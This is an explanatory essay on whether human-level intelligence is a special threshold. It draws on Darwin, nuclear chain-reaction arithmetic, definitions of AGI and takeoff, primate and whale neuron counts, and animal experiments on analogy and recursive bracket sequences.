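# Is human-level intelligence a special threshold? Animal minds, the human range and forecasts of superintelligence

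## Three questions about the human level

Philosophers have long asked whether human intelligence differs from that of other animals in kind or only in degree, and comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, still argue over it. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question too, because they want to know whether the human level is special and what will happen as machines pass it.

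The modern dispute starts with Charles Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however large, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* recounts that most Western philosophers before Darwin drew a sharp line between humans and animals: Aristotle defined the human being as the rational animal, and Descartes, who held that a rational mind needs language, regarded animals as soulless machines. Dissenters included Hume, who thought it obvious that animals think and reason, and the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who suggested more than two thousand years before Darwin that the boundaries between species' minds are fluid.

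Darwin called the gap between human and animal minds immense. He imagined an ape admitting that it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but could not shape a stone into a tool or solve a mathematical problem. Still, he argued that other animals have memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason, sometimes only in rudimentary form. He also thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, with countless gradations in between. On this continuity view, human and animal minds have the same capacities to different degrees.

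Much of Darwin's evidence was anecdotal, such as reports of sulky horses and of a bear that pawed the water to draw in a floating object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021 edition) suggests that he sometimes ascribed human properties to animals too hastily, and adds that comparative psychologists now prefer to think of species as different rather than as higher or lower. The continuity view therefore needs better evidence than Darwin had, and the experiments that might provide it came much later.

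Darwin was asking what sets human minds apart. Arguments about AI tend to run that question together with two others, which concern what happens as intelligence increases:

1. Do humans differ from other animals in kind, through some capacity that humans have and other animals lack altogether?
2. Is there a level of intelligence past which capability grows much faster?
3. Is there a cognitive ceiling at or near the human level, meaning a level of intelligence, or a set of ideas, that a kind of mind cannot get beyond?

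Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, humans are the only primates capable of vocal imitation, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but some other mammals, including seals, can do it too. This is a difference in kind between seals and chimpanzees, yet it has not put seals far ahead. Someone who finds a capacity that only humans have must therefore still show that this capacity is what put humans so far ahead of other animals.

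Faster growth past some level is also compatible with a ceiling, high or low. Dry wood below its ignition temperature only gets warm. Above that temperature, it burns and ignites the wood next to it until the wood runs out. Ignition works the same way in a match and a forest fire, but a match burns out in seconds and a forest fire can last for weeks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that progress could accelerate if AI systems speed up AI research, but that frictions usually bend such curves into an S-shape and nobody knows where the bend would come. So a forecaster can consistently expect an explosion that stops early, or a slow climb that continues far past the human level.

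A difference in degree can be enough to create a ceiling. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal has to remember at least four items to recognise that a sequence runs ABAB. An animal that can remember only three will never recognise the pattern, however long it looks. Its ceiling comes from having less memory than other animals. Someone who believes in continuity between animal and human minds can therefore accept that there are things a chimpanzee will never grasp, and may wonder whether the same is true of people.

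The ABAB case also shows why the words "degree" and "kind" cause so much trouble. Memory span varies by degree, but recognising ABAB is all or nothing, so two people who agree on every fact about the animal could still disagree about which word describes the difference. Here, a gap in performance counts as a difference of degree if it comes from a capacity that both minds have in different amounts, even when one of them fails completely. Darwin's view allowed for uniquely human abilities as long as they rested on something gradual. He wrote that if self-consciousness and abstraction were peculiar to humans, they might be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which in turn owed most to the long use of a developed language.

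### How a smooth change can have an abrupt effect

In a threshold effect, a small change in a smoothly varying quantity produces a large change in the outcome. An increase in memory span from three items to four is a modest example, and nuclear fission is a more dramatic one.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others leak out of the uranium pile or are absorbed by material that does not split. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter of a nuclear engineering textbook, defines the multiplication factor *k* as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* stays constant, a population that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

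With *k* at 0.99, the population shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 generations. With *k* at 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. A 2 per cent difference in *k* therefore changes the outcome by a factor of almost 500 million. The 1,000 generations could pass in a ten-thousandth of a second, because the lifetime of a neutron can be as short as a ten-millionth of a second, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

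The neutrons and their collisions are the same before and after *k* passes 1, and a measurement of *k* would show a smooth rise throughout. In that sense, a dead pile and a runaway one differ only in degree. A difference of degree can therefore have a large effect, so agreeing with Darwin still leaves open how much more a slightly better mind could do.

The effect of a change in *k* depends much more on where it falls than on its size. Raising *k* from 0.50 to 0.52, the same step of 0.02, makes little difference, because both populations still fall to one or two millionths of their starting size within 20 generations. Someone who had tested piles only in that range would have seen only small responses, and those results alone would have given no warning of a threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, he had a theory that put the threshold at exactly 1.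 There is no comparable theory of intelligence, so the smoothness of past progress is only weak evidence that no threshold is near, though it isn't evidence that one is near either.

Fermi's reactor also shows that a process can cross a threshold and still grow slowly. Workers had stacked uranium and graphite day by day, and the last step was to pull a neutron-absorbing rod out another 12 inches, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* reports that the pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 and a power of about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb. At that value of *k*, the neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double. The doubling took around two minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is about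 a tenth of a second per generation, a million times longer than the shortest neutron lifetimes. Growth was this slow because a small share of neutrons emerge only some time after an atom splits, and near the threshold the reaction can't grow without them. With *k* a little more than half a percent higher, the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and it explodes.

It is unclear how much of this applies to minds. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for clues about AI, warned in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) against confusing two unrelated jumps in the nuclear story. The first is the sudden change in a single pile when it goes critical, and only this one serves as a model for a threshold in intelligence. The second is historical. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times more potent. That jump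 came from a switch to a new source of energy, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart to it in AI.

Even then, the model needs something that multiplies. In fission, neutrons release more neutrons, which is why it matters so much whether the multiplication factor is 0.99 or 1.01. A bigger brain doesn't produce bigger brains in the same way, so anyone who applies the comparison to minds has to say what plays the neutrons' part. Candidates include knowledge that people pass on and add to, and AI systems that build better AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses fission as a warning about the second. The arithmetic shows that an abrupt effect is possible, but it can't settle whether one occurred in human evolution or will occur in AI development.

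### What the terms mean

"Human level" is a loose phrase, and some disagreements about it arise from different definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws a now common definition of intelligence from features that recur across many earlier proposals: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter did not think any definition could be objectively correct. Theirs has the advantage of applying to apes, people and machines without requiring them to think in similar ways. It also emphasizes breadth, so a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else has very little intelligence in this sense. Later work builds on a mathematical version of the definition, which places all agents on one continuum.

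Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the term similarly, with the median human as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. An AI could meet the lower standard but not the higher one, so "the human level" is a region within the human range, the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance.

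AI systems do not enter that region on every task at once. They are already far above people at some tasks and behind them at others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. If they are right, no AI will ever be human-level in the sense of having a human's profile of strengths and weaknesses.

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves open which humans it means and what tools they have. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter one, in which a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, and people with good enough tools could build a superintelligence and let it do the task for them. An AI could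 outperform every individual human who has ever lived and still not meet this definition. The looser definition is enough for most purposes, but the two definitions differ greatly, so a forecast of "superintelligence by" some date means little until the forecaster chooses one.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version in 2014. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his categories as a slow takeoff lasting decades to centuries, a moderate one lasting months to years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. Others use a different starting point. An analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy measures from the point where AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could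 automate all of them. Most of that period comes before AGI, and the analysis treats it as the more important subject of disagreement.

Forecasters have since tied the endpoints of takeoff to AI research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of slowdowns and pauses in AI development, takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though many people would call it alarmingly fast.

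### Why forecasters care about apes

Nobody has yet watched a machine go from the human level to far beyond it, so forecasters usually treat the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors as the nearest precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. Yet only humans have been to the moon. If a larger brain was enough to make that difference, enlarging AI models a few more times might bring a similar jump, and developers can enlarge a model far faster than evolution enlarged the brain. If humans instead acquired some capacity that apes lack altogether, the forecast depends on whether machines already have it, and scale alone might not supply it. A third possibility comes from the AI researcher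 Paul Christiano, who argues in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that chimpanzees were not under selection for technology or science. Simple changes could therefore have brought large gains, which AI developers would make gradually because they aim at useful abilities from the start. The comparison with apes is weaker evidence about whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, because no species has gone higher.

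## The case for continuity: human brains as enlarged primate brains

Darwin had to rely on anecdotes, but defenders of the continuity view now have cell counts suggesting that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. They also have an account, less well supported than the anatomy, of how an increase in an ordinary capacity could produce behaviour that looks entirely new.

### Counting neurons

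Textbooks used to say that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons, but nobody had counted the cells. In 2007 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed these figures, but none could name an original source, as Herculano-Houzel (2009) recounts in *The Human Brain in Numbers*.

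The established method was to count cells in thin slices under a microscope and extrapolate. That is slow for a large brain, and it is inaccurate when the samples are too few, because some regions hold far more neurons than others. Herculano-Houzel instead grinds the tissue in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so she can count cells by counting nuclei. She shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stains their DNA with a fluorescent dye, counts them in a few tiny samples and scales the count up to the full volume. She then uses an antibody that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons. In Scientific American she traces the idea to researchers in the 1970s who proposed estimating cell numbers from the total amount of DNA in a brain.

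The counts showed that brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, and brain mass rises in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55. In primates, the average neuron stays about the same size and the exponent is 1.056, so mass and neuron number grow almost in proportion. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain 35 times heavier but a primate brain 11 times heavier.

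The difference becomes enormous at human scale. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, or 54 times as many. A capybara brain enlarged to the human neuron count would be roughly 480 times heavier (54 to the power of 1.55), or 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's figure, from the rule for rodents in general, is 35 kilograms, about four times the heaviest brain known. The capuchin monkey's brain is smaller, at 52 grams, but has 3.7 billion neurons. Humans have about 23 times as many, so by the primate rule their brains should be nearly 28 times heavier, or a little over 1.4 kilograms, which is close to the 1.5-kilogram average in her sample of human brains.

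Herculano-Houzel left humans out when she fitted the primate rule, so its result for humans was a real prediction. For a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, the rule predicts 93 billion neurons, and her laboratory counted 86 billion in humans. The rule is less accurate for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and planning most depend, where it predicts 25 billion neurons and the count was 16 billion. She calls this slightly below expectations, but the shortfall is more than a third. The error doesn't weaken the continuity view, because it leaves no surplus of human cortical neurons to explain.

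The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data cannot justify a figure as exact as 86 billion, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Even the lowest estimate is about twice the number that the primate rule implies for a chimpanzee.

Even if the human brain has an ordinary total number of neurons, their distribution could be unusual. The region most often suspected of having a disproportionate share is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which is important for planning and self-control. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that this region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, a 2014 review, puts the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and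 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's, but those figures come from the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann and describe the extent of the tissue rather than the number of neurons. Researchers still disagree, and according to Harvard Griffin GSAS's *We're Not That Special* (November 2026), work by the doctoral student Mira Sinha adds to the evidence that the regions for higher-order cognition and social reasoning grew most. Chimpanzees have all these regions too, so uneven growth would complicate the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, but the difference would still be one of degree.

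### Humans, chimpanzees and elephants

The table's human figures come from Herculano-Houzel, its chimpanzee figures from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), and its elephant figures from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The chimpanzee's whole-brain total is an estimate from the primate rule.

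| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 27–30 billion (estimate) | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. It has 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, compared with about four in most mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra ones serve the trunk or communication by very low-pitched sound. The elephant's cortex has fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's, so its larger total does not rule out a link between intelligence and the number of cortical neurons.

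Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that intelligence tracks the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, elephants should be far more intelligent than people. After the count, the hypothesis covered only the cortex. The change is reasonable, given how unusual the elephant's cerebellum is, but because the elephant data influenced the choice of measure, they can't also count as an independent test of it.

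Neuron numbers also don't easily explain why human abilities so far exceed those of other primates. Herculano-Houzel points out that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. The increase from baboon to gorilla did not produce anything like agriculture or spaceflight. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability may grow exponentially with their number, perhaps with a threshold effect at some critical point. This is speculation, and researchers cannot test it with cell counts alone.

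### How more capacity could change behaviour

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), try to supply the missing mechanism. They use "capacity" to mean the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as perception, memory and inference. They think a genetic increase in this one general capacity is enough to explain what is special about human thought. They argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit a single special adaptation such as grammar, imitation or insight into other minds.

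Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that humans outperform other primates even on tasks that need none of those adaptations. In one test, food is hidden under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, while six-year-old children took 96. In another, macaques needed 400 trials to tell sequences apart as reliably as humans did after 30. Memories of single items also fade about three times faster in monkeys than in people. An animal that learns this slowly and forgets this quickly would probably fail a test of grammar or imitation even if it had a special faculty for it. Some of the gap may come from upbringing, since children have had years of practice at learning from adults, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction accounts for part of it.

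If the theory is right, other species should succeed at the easier versions of supposedly human tasks and fail as the load increases, and this is roughly what happens. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children mastered the third. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, yet animals seldom use one tool to make another, which requires keeping in mind a task within a task. Cantlon and Piantadosi interpret the evidence on relational reasoning and language the same way, though that evidence is much more contested.

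A little more memory should matter a lot because it can let a learner find rules in sequences instead of only memorising them. A learner can memorise the nine letters of *abbabbabb* or store the rule "repeat *abb*", which is shorter and also predicts what comes next. For a sequence as short as *ab*, any rule would be longer than the sequence. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that builds rules from simple operations such as pairing, repeating and reversing. They compared the length of every possible sequence with the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Short sequences had no program shorter than themselves, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable once memory could hold more than four or five items.

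Below that limit, an extra item of memory lets the learner store a slightly longer list. Around it, the same addition lets the learner replace lists with rules, which are shorter and so free up memory for further patterns. This threshold effect is what Cantlon and Piantadosi mean when they write that "differences in degree yield differences in kind". Theirs is still a strict continuity view, because the differences in kind are in behaviour and not in the underlying capacity.

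The threshold's existence is more certain than its exact position, because the length of the shortest program depends on which operations the modeller builds in. With sequences this short, choosing different operations could move the threshold by an item or more.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem in computer science. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the input's length, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which a device with a fixed number of internal states can check. Such a device can check that As and Bs alternate, but not that a run of As of any length is followed by an equally long run of Bs, because it would have to count without limit. The theorem shows how sharply memory can limit the rules a machine can use, but it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Every real brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking,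 both people and chimpanzees can recognise only regular patterns.

The larger weakness is that capacity is hard to measure directly. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge this, and also that researchers have yet to show experimentally that capacity causes the differences. Until researchers can measure it separately, they risk inferring an animal's capacity from the same failures it is supposed to explain.

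### Self-control and number memory

Tests of self-control are simple enough to give to many species, so they offer a partial check. Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species on two tasks in *The evolution of self-control* (2014). In one, an experimenter repeatedly hid food in one container and then moved it to another in full view, and the animal had to resist going back to the first. In the other, food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. Absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. This fits the idea of a general capacity that grows with the brain, although a correlation across species cannot show what the extra tissue does.

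Sources disagree about elephants' self-control. Cantlon and Piantadosi list them with apes and dolphins among the animals with the most self-control. But in Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants did badly on this kind of task because they may have too few prefrontal neurons. Poor results from elephants would be evidence that self-control depends on cortical neurons rather than brain size.

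A chimpanzee called Ayumu seems to contradict the idea that humans simply have more capacity. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that he beat university students at a memory game in which numerals flash on a touchscreen, blank squares cover them, and the player touches the squares in the order of the numerals they hide. His advantage was clearest when the numerals appeared for only a fraction of a second. Many people concluded that young chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans.

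But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. In a 2009 study, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave people extended practice, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that trained on such a task four times a week for a year, with 50 trials each time, or about 10,000 trials in total. The chimpanzees' scores were generally within the human range with five numerals, but with six they got 65 per cent right and humans got 80 per cent.

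So the game gives no good reason to think that chimpanzees have better memories than people, but it is a problem for the capacity theory. A chimpanzee that can remember five numerals already has about the capacity at which patterns start to become learnable in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model. If holding four or five items in memory were enough, chimpanzees should discover rules much as people do. A plausible reply is that remembering where things were is easier than working out how they relate. Chimpanzees do much worse at the card game in which players turn over matching pairs, where they struggle to track even four cards and people can track more than 12. But this reply implies that memory span on one task is a poor measure of capacity, and it makes capacity look less like a single quantity.

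### Clever birds and large whales

Crows make tools and parrots learn words, with brains much smaller than a monkey's. Birds are therefore some of the best evidence that intelligence depends on the number of neurons rather than brain size. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied Herculano-Houzel's method to birds and found that parrots and songbirds pack neurons into the forebrain far more densely than mammals do. *Neurons And Intelligence*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, gives densities of up to 200,000 neurons per milligram in birds, about 25,000 in humans and 7,000 in elephants. A small crow can thus have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey.

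The post also describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants rated the intelligence of sets of behaviours without knowing whether they belonged to a bird or a primate. Birds with more neurons received higher ratings than primates with fewer. This is suggestive at best, since participants judged written descriptions, not results from a common test. Bird anatomy may matter more, because birds lack the layered neocortex of mammals, so that structure can't be necessary for this level of intelligence.

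Whales were a more serious objection, because earlier researchers had estimated about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, over twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure is right, either pilot whales have remarkable abilities that we haven't observed or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the method on half the brain of a minke whale. They cut it into blocks, including 148 from the cortex, counted the neurons in every block and doubled the result. The cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate and a fifth of the human number, although it weighs well over 1.5 kilograms. The rule for whales and their hoofed relatives had predicted 2.9 billion.

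They also have a good explanation for the old figure, which is that the earlier team sampled too sparsely. That team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, less than one for each spot they sampled. Sparse sampling should have distorted the estimates for other cells much less, because those cells are far more common in whale cortex, and for them the old and new estimates roughly agree.

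This count comes from only one minke whale, and it was made by the laboratory whose theory required a low number. The figure of 37 billion neurons is for the pilot whale, a toothed whale only distantly related to the minke. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict about 3 billion for the pilot whale, but they did not count its neurons. The whale objection is much weaker than it was, though a direct count in a pilot whale could revive it.

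Neuron counts also leave out differences between the neurons themselves. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, so each one may be able to do less. Slate Star Codex quotes a review by the biologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who find that intelligence in mammals fits best with a combination of neuron number, packing density, the distance between neurons and the speed of their signals. Elephants and whales do poorly on the last three. All four are matters of degree, so they are compatible with the continuity view, but that view can no longer rest on neuron counts alone.

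### Whether growth is enough

Counting nuclei destroys the connections between neurons, and much of what a brain does depends on those connections. Wack (2026), a radiology researcher, argues in *Beyond scaling* that the important differences lie there. He sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, which covers whales and dolphins), each with its own arrangement for generating feedback signals and sending them back through the brain. He describes the move from one level to the next as "not parametric but architectural", meaning that more of the same arrangement would not achieve it.

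Wack's most interesting evidence concerns ion channels, the pores that carry electric current in and out of a neuron. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, the number of channels in the cortex follows a common rule that keeps the energy needed for computation in a given volume constant. Humans are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. He thinks human brains use the saved energy for white matter, the long-range wiring between regions.

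This matters because humans break this rule, whereas the case from neuron counts depends on humans following the rules. However, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a paper from Herculano-Houzel's side of the debate, reports that the human cortex has the volume of white matter expected for its number of neurons. If human brains do have more long-range wiring, it doesn't give them more white matter than expected, though it could still affect which regions the fibres connect. Wack's separate level for cetaceans is harder to defend if he means it as a step above humans, because the minke whale has fewer cortical neurons than the great apes, according to the new count, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find no solid behavioural evidence that whales and dolphins even match apes.

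Growth and rewiring may also go together, because signals travel further in a larger brain and keeping distant regions coordinated might require a different layout. If so, adding neurons to a chimpanzee's brain without rearranging it would not produce a human mind, and the simplest version of the continuity view would be wrong. But a brain with fewer channels and better connections could be doing more of the same things as a chimpanzee's, and faster. Nobody has a wiring diagram of either brain detailed enough to tell, so the dispute still depends on what the animals can and cannot do.

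## The case for a difference in kind, and the tests of it

People who believe in a difference in kind have to say which capacity separates humans from other animals. Their leading candidates are reasoning about relations, the recursion found in language, and memory for the order of events. Imagination and weighing evidence were once candidates too, but recent experiments with apes have made both harder to defend.

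Every candidate is difficult to test, because an experimenter can't explain the task to an animal and has to test the capacity through a simple action, such as pointing at a cup or pecking a screen. The animal may pass by using a simpler process, usually associative learning, in which it links a sight or an action with whatever tends to follow it. It may also fail because it is bored, inexperienced or confused by the set-up. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, warns against overlooking associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, but also against assuming that it is better than every more sophisticated explanation.

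### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, make the most ambitious claim. They accept that animals are good at perceiving relations, for example that two shapes look alike, but argue that only humans can compare relations that look nothing like each other. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the animals look different and so do their homes. The comparison works because the bird and the dog play the same role. Penn and colleagues think this ability helps to explain language, culture, insight into other minds and reasoning about hidden causes.

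They argue for a difference in kind, though their account can sound like Darwin's view. They describe humans and animals as differing in how closely they approximate a "physical symbol system", which, like a computer, handles symbols according to their place in a structure. But they also hold that only humans have the mental processes needed to do this systematically.

The standard test is relational matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample, such as two identical shapes (AA), and must choose between another identical pair (BB) and a mismatched pair (CD). If the sample is mismatched, the mismatched pair is correct. The choices share no shapes with the sample, so the animal has to match on whether the shapes are the same or different. Chimpanzees have passed this test with pairs, as have three orangutans and a gorilla with no language training. Baboons have passed it with as few as three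 or four items in the sample, and pigeons with 16. Crows may have passed it too, since *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) lists analogical reasoning among their known abilities.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any idea of sameness. It only has to choose the display that is about as varied as the sample. One measure of variety is entropy, which equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of icons when they are all different. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons have 0. If an animal relies on variety, shrinking the display from 16 icons to two should make "different" harder to recognise but should not affect "same".

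In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern. They trained two baboons and two people on 16-icon displays, then cut the sample display to two icons. The people's performance did not change significantly. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The study had only two baboons, but it is hard to see why an animal with an all-or-nothing concept of sameness would fail only when the icons differed.

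The problem with this reply is that it applies to every version of the test. Two different icons are always more varied than two identical ones, so an animal sensitive enough to variety would always pass. Penn and colleagues accept this and conclude that the task cannot demonstrate a concept of sameness even in principle. A perfect score would therefore neither refute their view if it came from a crow nor support it if it came from a person.

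A better test is whether animals carry the idea of sameness from one task to another. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair taught baboons to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to tell food from other things. The baboons then had to treat two foods, or two non-foods, as "same". They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80 per cent of new pairs right, whereas someone who already understood "same" would only have had to notice that it now referred to category instead of appearance.

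Scale models offer another test that doesn't depend on matching. Valerie Kuhlmeier and Sarah Boysen let seven chimpanzees watch an experimenter hide a miniature soda can in a model of a room or enclosure, then sent them to find the real can in the full-sized space. Six of the seven beat chance when each hiding place looked different, but only two did when the hiding places looked alike and the chimpanzees had to rely on position. Children understand such models by the age of three. Even those two chimpanzees may have learned to link particular spots in the model with spots in the full-sized space, because the hiding places stayed in the same four locations throughout.

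The best evidence against Penn and colleagues comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah, whose trainers had taught her to use plastic tokens. In 1981 researchers reported that she could judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also completed analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests suggested that she did this by counting how many features had changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading. Counting features can't easily explain the padlock result, but she had known those objects for a long time, and by 2008 nobody had repeated the result with her or any other animal.

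Penn and colleagues conclude that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning in animals. This is too strong, because most of their review shows only that animals could have passed the tests by simpler means, not that they did. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, adds that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might do better. The weaker claim, that no animal has clearly drawn an analogy between dissimilar relations, is better supported. A more recent review, *In search of the socioaffective and cognitive origins of humanity*, still lists abstract relational reasoning as one of two capacities in which humans may be distinct, along with understanding that someone else holds a false belief.

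### Recursion and nested sequences

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky attribute the difference to a single operation they call Merge. It joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to something else, and so on without limit. Merge is therefore recursive, meaning that it can apply to its own output. Berwick and Chomsky think Merge must have appeared in one step, because there is no halfway stage between joining things a fixed number of times and joining them without limit.

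Recursion makes it possible to nest one clause inside another. In "the mouse the cat chased ran", the clause "the cat chased" sits inside "the mouse ran", so a listener has to remember "the mouse" while working through the inner clause and then connect "the mouse" to "ran".

In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues used brackets instead of words to test people and rhesus monkeys on nesting. The participants learned to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as { } and { [ ] }. They then saw the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], together for the first time. A nested answer, ( [ ] ), would suggest that they had learned the structure, while a crossed answer, ( [ ) ], would suggest that they had learned only to put opening brackets first. Human adults gave nested answers between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *Crows outthink monkeys, can grasp recursive patterns*.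 The monkeys gave nested and crossed answers equally often at first, but preferred nested ones after more training.

Liao and colleagues repeated the test with two carrion crows, and rewarded any order on the new combinations so that the birds could not learn the right answer during the test. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random pecking would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time. The crows gave nested answers in 80 of 212 trials (38 per cent) and crossed answers in 38 trials (18 per cent). They did about as well as three- and four-year-old children and better than the monkeys did on their first attempt, although more than a third of the crows' answers fitted no pattern.

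Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot have a simpler explanation, which Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, find convincing. The experimenters had drawn a border around every closing bracket to help define the order. A crow could learn to leave bordered symbols until last, and so begin with two opening brackets, say ( and then [. In training, ] had always come straight after [, so the crow would then peck ], leaving only ). The resulting order is perfectly nested, but the crow need not understand nesting to produce it. According to Scientific American, the monkeys' brackets had the same borders, so the objection applies to them too.

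Liao and colleagues had anticipated some of this by testing three pairs of brackets, where only six of 720 orders are nested. The crows gave a nested answer in 579 of 1,343 trials (43 per cent). The most important trials combined pairs from the same position in two different training lists, for example two outer pairs and a middle one. The crows could not rely on a memorised list in these trials, yet 31 per cent of their answers were nested. Liao and colleagues call this compelling evidence of recursion, because no opening bracket in such a set had a closing bracket that always came next.

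However, the middle pairs had been inner pairs in the earlier experiments, so the crows had already practised closing them straight away. If a crow pecks the three opening brackets, closes the most recent one and guesses between the other two, it will produce a nested order half the time. The crows' 31 per cent is far more than random pecking would produce, but it doesn't rule out a strategy like this.

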